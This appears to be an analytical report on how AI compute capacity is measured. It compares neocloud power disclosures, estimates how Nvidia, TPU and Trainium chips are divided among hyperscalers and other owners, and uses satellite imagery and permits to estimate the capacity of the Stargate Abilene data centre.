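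CoreWeave uses "contracted power" to mean power it has secured from landlords and other suppliers. Nscale may use "contracted" to mean capacity that customers have agreed to rent, because it also describes the value of its customer contracts as "active and contracted". If so, CoreWeave's contracted power is more like Nscale's 10 GW figure than its 1.37 GW figure.

The power measure can also vary within one company. *Neoclouds* (measuredai, 2026) reports that Nscale rents 40 MW of IT power in Madison, North Carolina, and 323 MW of gross power, which is roughly facility power, in Ward County, Texas. Nscale describes Madison only as having "up to 40 MW of capacity". At the PUE of 1.3 listed in Baxtel's *Nscale*, Madison would need 52 MW of facility power. Adding 40 to 323 for a company total would mix the two measures.

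The Texas lease shows how misleading this can be. The landlord charges rent on gross power, and the lease originally covered 234 MW, which at a PUE of 1.4 would supply only about 74,000 GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an initial 240 MW for a campus of about 104,000 GPUs, which suggests IT power because that many GB300s need 235 MW of it. An amendment in February 2026 raised the lease to 323 MW, enough for about 102,000 GPUs at the same PUE, but the landlord doesn't expect to deliver the extra power until the second half of 2027.

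CoreWeave had over 3.5 GW of contracted power in March 2026, according to measuredai, and over 4.6 GW in September. Here too, it hasn't made clear whether it means IT power or gross power. Its largest planned site, the Helios campus in Texas, will have 526 MW of IT power and 800 MW of gross power, which is 1.52 times as much. Contracted power is probably IT power, as active power seems to be, but we can't use GPU counts to confirm that for buildings that are still empty.

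Contracts can also lapse, as an agreement for a 180 MW expansion in Indiana did in June 2026. CoreWeave left a planned 2 GW campus in Texas after the developer, Poolside, failed to bring the first GPUs online by the deadline.

### Oracle's "delivered" GPUs

On its September 2026 earnings call, Oracle said it had "delivered" 131,000 GPUs at Stargate Abilene in the quarter from June to August. Investors can use this figure to judge how fast Oracle is filling the site, but it doesn't show whether the GPUs were running. They could have been in crates, in racks under test, or already handed over to OpenAI, so State of AI Report classes them as "installing".

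That may be too cautious. Oracle also said that six of the eight buildings had been "delivered to the customer", which sounds like a handover, and many of the GPUs may well have been working by the end of August. But in this business, handover and the start of paid service are separate events. According to EconoTimes, for example, one of Nscale's agreements with Anthropic starts the service term for each batch of capacity only once Anthropic has accepted that batch.

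The 131,000 GPUs are also only one quarter's deliveries at one site, so the figure leaves out earlier deliveries and the rest of Oracle's cloud. Oracle didn't name the chip on the call, but if the GPUs were all Blackwells and all running, they would use 272–296 MW of IT power.

### Nebius and IREN

Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud formed from what was left of Yandex after it sold its Russian businesses, reports "contracted" and "connected" power. On a November 2025 call, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Nebius Group NV* (2025), it set targets of 2.5 GW contracted and 800 MW to 1 GW connected by the end of 2026. It expected to have 220 MW connected at the end of 2025, according to Parameter (2025). By August 2026, Nebius had raised the contracted target to 5 GW, according to Webull.

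BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025) describes connected power as "fully built data centers". Such a data centre may still have no GPUs, so connected power falls between contracted and active power. Nscale would not count a data centre without GPUs as active, and CoreWeave might not either. None of these accounts specifies whether its figures are for IT power or facility power.

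IREN, a former bitcoin miner, owns data centres and rents out GPUs. Its published figures are mostly commitments: 200 MW for Microsoft, and agreements to buy more than 50,000 B300s, with deliveries through the second half of 2026. Those GPUs would need about 113 MW of IT power. State of AI Report lists them as announced, so the figures don't show how much capacity IREN has in operation.

### The figures side by side

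The nearest common date is around the end of September 2026, though Nebius's figures are year-end targets. Blank cells are unknown.

| Provider | Date | Capacity | Stage | Power measure | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 30 September | over 4.6 GW | Contracted | | | Third-quarter results |
| CoreWeave | 30 September | over 1.7 GW | Active | IT (inferred) | | Third-quarter results |
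| Nebius | 31 December (target) | 5 GW | Contracted | | | Webull |
| Nebius | 31 December (target) | 800 MW–1 GW | Connected | | | Alpha Spread |
| Nscale | 31 August | 1.37 GW | Active and contracted | | | EconoTimes |
| Nscale | 31 August | 55 MW | Active | IT (probable) | 25,000 | ServerNews |
| Oracle, Abilene only | June–August | | Delivered | | 131,000 | State of AI Report |
| IREN | 1 October | 200 MW | Contracted to a customer | | | State of AI Report |
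| IREN | 1 October | | Announced | | over 50,000 | State of AI Report |

Ranked by each company's largest capacity figure, Nebius comes first, just ahead of CoreWeave. This ranking compares a December target with a September total, but a reader skimming press reports could easily do the same.

### Converting to active IT power

CoreWeave's active power figure needs no conversion if it still refers to IT power, as earlier evidence indicated. Nscale's figure is 47–55 MW. Nebius's can only be estimated from revenue, which gives a much rougher result.

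CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion on an average of about 1.6 GW, or $2.3 million per megawatt. Nebius had revenue of $980.8 million in the same quarter, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). At CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt, Nebius would have had about 430 MW of active IT power.

The method can be tested on Nscale. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $140.6 million for the first half of 2026. About $37 million of that came in the first quarter, which leaves $104 million for the second. CoreWeave earned about $2.1 million per megawatt in the second quarter, so the method gives an estimate of 50 MW for Nscale. Nscale reported 55 MW two months later. The match is encouraging, but one small company is a weak test, and Nscale was probably growing over those two months.

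Nebius may also earn more per megawatt than CoreWeave. A megawatt of B200s rented around the clock at $3 per GPU-hour would bring in $3.2 million a quarter, and at that rate Nebius would need only about 310 MW to earn its revenue. At $1.9 million per megawatt, it would need about 520 MW. A range of 300–500 MW seems reasonable.

In the next table, the low end of the range for headline capacity applies if the figure is facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and the high end applies if it is IT power.

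| Provider | Headline capacity | Headline as IT power | Active IT power | Active ÷ published headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | over 4.6 GW | 3.3–4.6 GW | about 1.7 GW | 37% |
| Nebius | 5 GW (target) | 3.6–5.0 GW | 0.3–0.5 GW | 6–10% |
| Nscale | 1.37 GW | 1.0–1.37 GW | 0.047–0.055 GW | 3–4% |
| IREN | 200 MW | 143–200 MW | | |
| Oracle | | | | |

Changing which stage of construction is compared moves CoreWeave from slightly behind Nebius to three to six times its size, and from about 3 times Nscale's size to more than 30 times. Uncertainty about PUE could change a figure by at most 40%, so the stage of construction matters far more than the power measure in these comparisons.

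Oracle would probably rank above Nebius and Nscale. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, 824 MW of IT power, is larger than either company's active total. But that estimate doesn't come from Oracle's delivery figure, and it leaves out the rest of Oracle's cloud.

### Why companies report contracted power

Companies have good reason to report power they can't use yet, because power is scarce and slow to obtain. In its S-1, Nscale named long development times and access to reliable, large-scale power as constraints on AI infrastructure. It plans to generate electricity on site in West Virginia, partly to avoid waiting for utilities (Data Center Frontier, *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale*). Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, told shareholders that the only real constraint on revenue growth in 2025 was "the amount of capacity we can bring online" (Oninvest,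 *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta*, 2025). Demand still exceeded supply in August 2026 (Singh, *Nebius powers past estimates as customers race to secure AI computing power*). The megawatts running today are of little use to an investor forecasting revenue for 2028.

CoreWeave's record supports this argument. It had about 2.3 GW contracted but not active in September 2025, and it activated about half that amount over the next year.

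The main objection is that power is only part of the cost of a data centre. The Information puts the cost of 1 GW of Nvidia servers at upwards of $50 billion. Epoch AI estimates $1.3 billion for 33 MW at Sines, or $39 billion per gigawatt. At these prices, the 1.3 GW that Nscale had contracted but not activated in August would cost $51–66 billion. Nscale had raised just over $4.9 billion in the year or so to March, and announced $3.36 billion in convertible notes in September. It disclosed in the S-1 that it had no binding commitments for the financing its Anthropic contracts required. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* makes the same objection, and The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* adds that the West Virginia campus isn't due to have its first 2 GW of power until 2028.

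Nebius has more money but a similar gap between its planned spending and its power target. In August it planned to spend $20–25 billion in 2026, enough for roughly 400–640 MW at the same prices, while aiming for 5 GW of contracted power. In November it ran into construction problems, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026).

Each company also seems to headline the figure that shows what it most needs to prove. Nscale has very little active capacity, so it does better to advertise its contracts. Oracle already has an enormous customer at Abilene and needs to show that it can deliver. CoreWeave has strong figures for both active and contracted power, and publishes both. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the figures, and it means that the measure a company leaves out may be the more informative one.

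### What securities law requires

US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about anything material, including capacity. If Nscale called an empty building "online and revenue generating" in its S-1, investors who bought shares in the offering could sue. But the law doesn't define active or contracted power, or require companies to report IT power rather than facility power.

Financial figures face stricter rules than capacity figures. According to Rijo, Nscale's S-1 had to include audited accounts, but only for two years instead of three because Nscale qualifies as an "emerging growth company". An audit of the accounts doesn't verify megawatt figures. Nebius told investors on its November 2025 call that it had reconciled its non-standard financial measures with standard accounting ones, according to a transcript from Futu (2025). The rule requiring this reconciliation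 doesn't cover connected power, which isn't a financial measure.

Guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2020 comes closer. It asks companies to define the operating metrics they use in the management discussion in their filings, explain how they calculate them and disclose changes in method. But each company can still write its own definition, and the guidance doesn't cover remarks on earnings calls, such as Oracle's.

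Companies have more legal leeway when they state targets. Nebius began its call by warning that actual results might differ materially from its forward-looking statements. US law protects companies from private lawsuits over many such forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering. Nscale therefore has more legal reason to be careful in its S-1 than Nebius does when it announces a 5 GW target.

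The commission does set common definitions in some industries. Oil companies, for example, must report proved reserves under a fixed definition and list separately any probable or possible reserves they choose to report.

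## Nvidia's customers: dividing chip sales among cloud providers

Buyers define capacity in their own ways, so it helps to start with the sellers. A few companies sell nearly all the world's AI chips, and Nvidia, the largest, reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses vendors' revenue to estimate how many chips each has sold, then divides those chips among their probable owners. The resulting AI Chip Owners explorer covers the largest US hyperscalers and cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

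### From revenue to chips

For each type of chip, the calculation is:

number of chips = hardware revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

Nvidia splits its data centre revenue into networking and "compute", which includes a little software and cloud revenue. In the year to January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware, and infers from Nvidia's earnings calls that Hopper GPUs made up about 80% of sales in 2023 and 2024. It estimates that the average price of a Hopper in 2024 was about $28,200. If 97% of compute revenue came from hardware, Nvidia sold about $79 billion of Hoppers, or 2.8 million GPUs, close to Epoch AI's own figure of about 2.7 million for 2024.

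Price is the hardest input to estimate. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, and some are for a whole server rather than the GPU alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check in late 2025 by disclosing how many GPUs the company had shipped outside China through October.

| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million |
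| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million |

Huang said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so his figure means 3 million GPUs. The model's total is 2% low in GPUs and about 7% low in H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e gap is larger because the model includes too few of the faster chips.

The Hopper row is a weaker test of the method than the Blackwell row. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total close to what it had been before the fix. For Blackwell, the model's estimate was 15% too low.

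### Direct customers and final owners

Nvidia's filings also give the share of revenue that comes from its largest customers, without naming them. These figures are for direct customers, who may not be companies such as Microsoft or Meta. Nvidia's *Segment Information* includes distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators in that group, alongside cloud companies and AI developers.

If Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, bought GPUs, built them into racks and sold the racks to Microsoft and Amazon, it would appear in Nvidia's filing as one very large customer. Its purchases would not show how many chips each cloud company received. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

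Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia's two biggest anonymous buyers were direct customers and might not be the final users. It also quoted an analyst who was reassured that these customers had plenty of cash and would spend lavishly on data centres. That description fits hyperscalers, but the buyers may have been server makers.

Nvidia's statements about hyperscalers are more useful because they seem to include chips bought through intermediaries. Epoch AI argues that hyperscalers could hardly account for half of Nvidia's revenue through direct purchases alone, because so much of its hardware passes through server makers. Nvidia estimates its indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. The hyperscaler percentages are therefore probably estimates too, though Nvidia has far more information than outsiders do.

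### What Nvidia counts as a hyperscaler

Until early 2026, Nvidia gave these percentages in remarks on earnings calls, and the customer category they covered kept changing. Epoch AI assumes that "large cloud service providers" meant Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that "hyperscalers" meant those four plus Meta.

In May 2026, Nvidia replaced the remarks with a table of dollar figures going back to early 2024. "Hyperscale" covers "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". The rest of the data centre business falls under "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", or ACIE. Three months later, Nvidia moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale and revised the whole series.

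| Quarter ending | Nvidia's remark at the time | Hyperscale share, May version | Hyperscale share, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers: roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers: about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers: just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers: about 50% | 58% | 59% |
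| January 2026 | Hyperscalers: slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | | | 55% |
| October 2026 | | | 56% |

The last row uses the $60.1 billion for Hyperscale and $47.5 billion for ACIE reported in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Some of Nvidia's early remarks don't fit Epoch AI's reading of them. Under that reading, cloud providers without Meta had a larger share than Hyperscale, which includes Meta, in the quarters ending July 2024 and April 2025. Most likely, Nvidia was also counting other companies as cloud providers at the time, perhaps a large neocloud such as CoreWeave.

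The difference between the two versions of the table gives the unnamed company's purchases. It bought $4.7 billion of hardware in the quarter to April 2025, only $0.3 billion in the next, and $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026. The company is probably not CoreWeave, since $0.3 billion buys about 6,000 Blackwells and CoreWeave was adding tens of thousands around then. SpaceX is a good candidate. Nvidia cited "a change in their business model" and made the switch for the quarter from May to July 2026, just as SpaceX began renting out its data centres. Large, irregular purchases also fit a company that builds a few huge sites. In the year to January 2025, the purchases came to $6.1 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the 200,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1, which is a reasonable price with networking included.

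If the company is SpaceX, Epoch AI's figure for xAI is much too low as a count of chips owned. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, based on data centre capacity in operation. The company in Nvidia's table spent another $18.1 billion in the year to January 2026. At about $47,000 per Blackwell, including its share of the rack's cost, that would buy 385,000 GPUs, for a total of roughly 1.2 million H100e including the Hoppers. Epoch AI warns that its figure for xAI lags behind deliveries.

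The May version is better for checking Epoch AI's estimates because it leaves this company out. For the year to January 2026, Hyperscale makes up 55% of data centre revenue. Epoch AI had estimated "over 55%" for the five hyperscalers in a methodology written the month before Nvidia published its table. The match is worse for the previous year, when Hyperscale's share was 47% and Epoch AI's estimate was roughly 53%. Nvidia doesn't list the members of Hyperscale, so the comparison relies on a guess that they are mainly the same five companies.

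### Splitting the total among five companies

Nvidia's table gives no figures for individual hyperscalers, so Epoch AI relies on Bloomberg analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. It also uses estimates from the market-research firm Omdia of how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: GPUs bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to total revenue | Epoch AI: share of data centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same, 2025 |
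|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | | 125,000 | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total sales was well below Epoch AI's, possibly because it covered only part of the year. Epoch AI therefore uses only the ratios between Omdia's figures for the five companies, scaling them to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue. After this scaling, the two sources have the same total and similar shares for each company. Epoch AI averages and rounds these shares, then divides them by 0.88 to convert them to shares of data centre revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

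Google's 8% looks a little high. Bloomberg's latest share converts to 6.4% and Omdia's to 7.2%, and only an older Bloomberg estimate, from August 2024, supports 8%. Meta's share is even less certain. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's count, but it never confirmed whether it had.

For 2025, Epoch AI had no new analyst estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's sales, so it checked the shares it used against the customers' capital spending (capex). Nvidia's data centre revenue for the year to January 2026 was $193.7 billion. At a share of 21%, Microsoft would have spent $41 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 37% of its capex of about $110 billion. At 11%, Meta would have spent $21 billion, or 30% of its $72 billion. Epoch AI thought this too low because it would mean that Nvidia's share of Meta's capex had fallen during a boom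 in AI spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13%, which brings Nvidia's share of Meta's capex to 35%.

That adjustment is reasonable but not well established. Epoch AI built a separate model that estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex. It put Meta's share at 11%, the figure Epoch AI had rejected, and Microsoft's at 18%. Both results are close enough to the analysts' estimates to rule out a large error, but capex can't settle a difference of two or three percentage points.

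Capex is less informative about the other three. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, and Google spends heavily on data centres for its own chips. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half as much as Meta. But it leases its buildings, so nearly all of that money goes on equipment, and Epoch AI therefore estimates Oracle's share at 7–8% rather than the 6% implied by capex alone.

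Media reports suggest that Amazon and Google did not cut back on Nvidia chips as they made more of their own. Each had reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, and $10 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) announced that Amazon would deploy another 2 million GPUs over the next two years, or about 250,000 a quarter.

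### The discount correction

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because large buyers pay less. Let P be the price that ordinary customers pay, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. The average price across all customers is:

average price = h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − h·d)

A hyperscaler pays P(1 − d). Dividing the average price by the hyperscaler's price shows how many more chips it gets per dollar than the average price implies:

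correction = (1 − h·d) ÷ (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds. If h is the hyperscalers' share of revenue, 0.5, a 5% discount gives 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06. Microsoft's 21% of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22% of the chips. Strictly, h should be the hyperscalers' share of chips, but this changes the result by less than half a percent.

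The 2024 figures need a larger correction because of export rules. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue that year, mostly through downgraded chips that US hyperscalers had no reason to buy. A company that accounted for 21% of Nvidia's total revenue would therefore account for 24% of the 87% earned outside China. Epoch AI's written method instead assumes that a hyperscaler's share of data centre revenue equals its share of revenue from Nvidia's best chips. This assumption alone would make the 2024 hyperscaler figures about 13% too low.

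Epoch AI's high estimate of the hyperscalers' revenue share happens to offset this. Nvidia's figure of 47% for Hyperscale is 54% of revenue outside China, close to the roughly 53% that Epoch AI used. By 2025, China's share of revenue was small enough to matter much less.

### Google, Amazon and AMD chips

Epoch AI finds that Google held the most AI computing capacity of any company at the end of 2025, even though Microsoft buys more than twice as much from Nvidia. The reason is the TPU, a chip Google designs with Broadcom, which arranges the manufacturing and sells the finished chips to Google. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and roughly 65% of it, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that $13 billion to Google.

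TPUs have no price list, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUv7, the newest generation it covers, costs Google about $12,000, or $5,200 per H100 equivalent. A Blackwell GPU costs $33,000–42,000, or $13,000–17,000 per H100 equivalent. Google therefore gets two to three times as much rated computing power per dollar from TPUs as it would from Blackwell GPUs, although the TPU price leaves out networking.

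The mix of TPU generations is more uncertain than the number of chips. When Epoch AI revised the mix in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their computing capacity rose by 36%. Google's lead over Microsoft depends partly on such assumptions.

Epoch AI made a bigger revision to its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips. It first estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on two large data centres and guesses about their share of the total. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. The correction removed over 700,000 H100e from Amazon's total, nearly as much as CoreWeave's whole operating fleet. Epoch AI says it is least confident in its Trainium estimates and most confident in its Nvidia estimates.

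AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs sold to many customers, is small by comparison, with just over $5 billion in AI GPU revenue in 2024. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the units sold of AMD's main AI chip that year, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI doubts that Meta and Microsoft together bought 80%, and it puts Meta's share for 2025 at 30–60%. This uncertainty makes little difference to Meta's total because so few AMD chips are involved.

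Google used to keep all of its custom chips (TPUs) and rent some out, so every TPU that Broadcom sold counted as Google's. Anthropic became an exception by ordering $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI found no sign of deliveries in 2025, so the end-of-2025 estimates still count all TPUs as Google's.

Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. At 1,700 W of IT power each, that is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Some analysts expect more than 4 million TPUs in 2026, so Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's share at 10–20%. A researcher who still assigned all TPUs to Google would overstate Google's purchases by that share, and would count those chips twice if Anthropic also listed them.

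Anthropic's $21 billion order works out to $35,000 for each of 600,000 chips, nearly three times what Epoch AI estimates Google pays. The order may include complete racks and networking, or cover more than the 1 GW due in 2026. Anthropic may also pay a higher price than Google. Dividing the order by Google's price, which gives 1.75 million chips, is therefore not yet a reliable way to estimate how many TPUs Anthropic is getting.

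### Ownership at the end of 2025

The five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An earlier version of the estimates had lower figures but also showed an increase, from 60% to about two-thirds. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia chips alone is around 60%, and TPUs and Trainium account for most of the difference.

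Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100e, which Epoch AI later raised to about 20 million for the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' share would then be about 14 million. A blank cell below means that the estimate has no interval.

| Owner | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | about 14 million | |
| CoreWeave, including chips in storage | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 |
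| xAI | 550,000 | |
| Chinese companies: Huawei chips sold in 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |
| Chinese companies: Nvidia chips bought officially | 400,000 | |
| Tesla (September 2025, company figure) | 120,000 | |

Epoch AI says xAI's total is between one-seventh and one-quarter of the Nvidia capacity owned by each of the four largest hyperscalers. This implies that each of the four owns roughly 2.2 to 3.9 million H100e of Nvidia chips, not counting chips of its own design. The Chinese rows exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

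The estimated ranges for two hyperscalers can overlap even when it's clear which is larger. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 and 14 million GPUs, and Microsoft bought 21% of them and Meta 13%. Microsoft would have 1.7 to 2.9 million and Meta 1.0 to 1.8 million. The ranges overlap, but Microsoft is ahead whatever the total, because an error in Nvidia's sales changes both figures by the same proportion. Epoch AI warns about this, but the warning applies much less to a comparison of Google and Microsoft, since an error in the number of TPUs changes only Google's figure.

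All these estimates are closer to the number of chips sold than the number running. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was about a sixth of its data centre revenue over the previous four years. If most of the hardware sold that quarter was still with server makers or waiting for installation at the end of December, considerably fewer chips were running than customers owned.

Epoch AI's published series stops at the end of 2025 because the data for early 2026 weren't final when it made the estimate. Nvidia's figures suggest that the hyperscalers' share of its chips has fallen since. In the May version of the table, Hyperscale made up 55% of revenue in the year to January 2026 and 50% in the quarter to April. However, if analysts are right that TPU production will double in 2026, Google's purchases will have the opposite effect, so the 71% could have moved in either direction.

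### The "Other" group

Epoch AI puts roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing capacity in an "Other" category, which excludes the hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave and Chinese customers. It thinks neoclouds may own most of this capacity but knows of no full breakdown. The rest belongs to companies such as Tesla and to national "sovereign AI" projects, many of which are themselves neoclouds.

Nvidia's new categories don't help much here. ACIE mixes neoclouds with factories, government projects and ordinary companies. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reports that AI cloud revenue within ACIE more than tripled in a year, but Nvidia's revenue table doesn't show it separately. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers outside the hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data centre business, as Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center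 business comes from…*

Nvidia's ACIE revenue, which covers sales outside the hyperscalers, was $120 billion from February to October 2026. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, could have added roughly 409,000 B200s in the first nine months of the year, which would have cost around $19 billion, or about a sixth of that total. The other $100 billion or so would buy about 2 million Blackwells. Nebius probably has 140,000 to 240,000 GPUs in its entire fleet, judging by its estimated power, and Nscale has 50,000. Some of the unaccounted-for GPUs will be in transit or in company server rooms, but the neoclouds that publish enough for individual estimates own a small part of what Nvidia is selling outside the hyperscalers.

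CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 owned less than 852,000 H100e in total at the end of 2025. But the "Other" group holds a quarter of all Nvidia capacity, which is at least 4 million H100e, so if neoclouds owned most of that group, they had at least 2 million. For both claims to be right, more than a million H100e would have to belong to neoclouds in Asia and the Middle East, or to Western ones too small to make the top 16.

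## Stargate Abilene: measuring a data centre from images and permits

Sales figures give a rough idea of how many chips a company owns, but they don't show where the chips are or whether they are running. Buildings are easier to check, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a site's capacity from these images, permits and company statements.

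Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where Oracle runs GPUs for OpenAI, is a good case to follow because so much evidence about it is public. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a start date for each of the campus's eight buildings, which together have 824 MW of IT power.

### Finding the site and dating its construction

Abilene was already in an older Epoch AI database of GPU clusters, but other sites take some searching to find. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory, they look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation.

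Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images at about 30 cm per pixel or finer. At Abilene, land clearing began around the end of May 2024, and the first building was running about 16 months later.

| Buildings | Estimated start of full operation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | Satellite image; Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live |
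| 2 | 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing; satellite image from January |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | Finished exteriors in March; Oracle's statement in April |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | Comparison with the progress of Building 3 |

Images show much more clearly when a building's exterior was built than when the building began operating. The image from 26 September 2025 shows many neatly parked cars at Building 1, but trucks and construction equipment still at Building 2. Epoch AI therefore counted only Building 1 as operational, although Crusoe's "first phase" consisted of both buildings.

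The same kind of inference failed the next spring. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars outside. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction.

The 590 MW used in the check on CoreWeave's fleet has the same origin. It matches four buildings at 147 MW of facility power each, the estimate Epoch AI settled on. Half of that capacity wasn't in use yet.

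The November date for Buildings 7 and 8 is a projection. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September. Epoch AI assumed Building 3 started in April, seven months after that image, so it expected Building 8 to start seven months after March. Its timeline now gives 23 May as Building 3's start date, which would move Building 8's to about 18 November. The difference is small, but the latest high-resolution image is from July, and Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. A company statement supports only 618 MW of the 824 MW listed as current.

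Even if the November date is right, the campus is late. Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that it would pass 1 GW of facility power, which takes seven buildings, in July 2026.

### From fans to megawatts

For a building with visible cooling equipment, Epoch AI uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must remove along with the heat from the computers. Total cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and facility power.

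A regression on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products predicts the capacity of one cooling unit from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. At Abilene, the images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each. Epoch AI identified these as air-cooled chillers, which cool liquid in a closed loop and blow the waste heat into the air. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* confirms this.

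A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a clean test of the regression. It has seven cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it, and each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 W:

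144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the permit confirms only the capacity of the towers, not the computers' power use. At the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling could serve 175 to 210 MW of IT power. If Google installed spare towers, the IT power would be lower still.

### From chips to megawatts, and back

If a company has disclosed how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI can calculate the power without looking at the cooling:

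IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead factor is the usual 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but the inputs are harder to get.

Crusoe (2025) announced that each Abilene building could operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, this means 50,000 full racks per building, or 3.6 million GPUs, which would need about 7.5 GW. A building would need 209 MW if Crusoe was counting superchips, or 105 MW if it was counting single GPUs. Crusoe also expected the first two buildings to bring 206 MW online in 2025, or 103 MW each, so it must have meant single GPUs.

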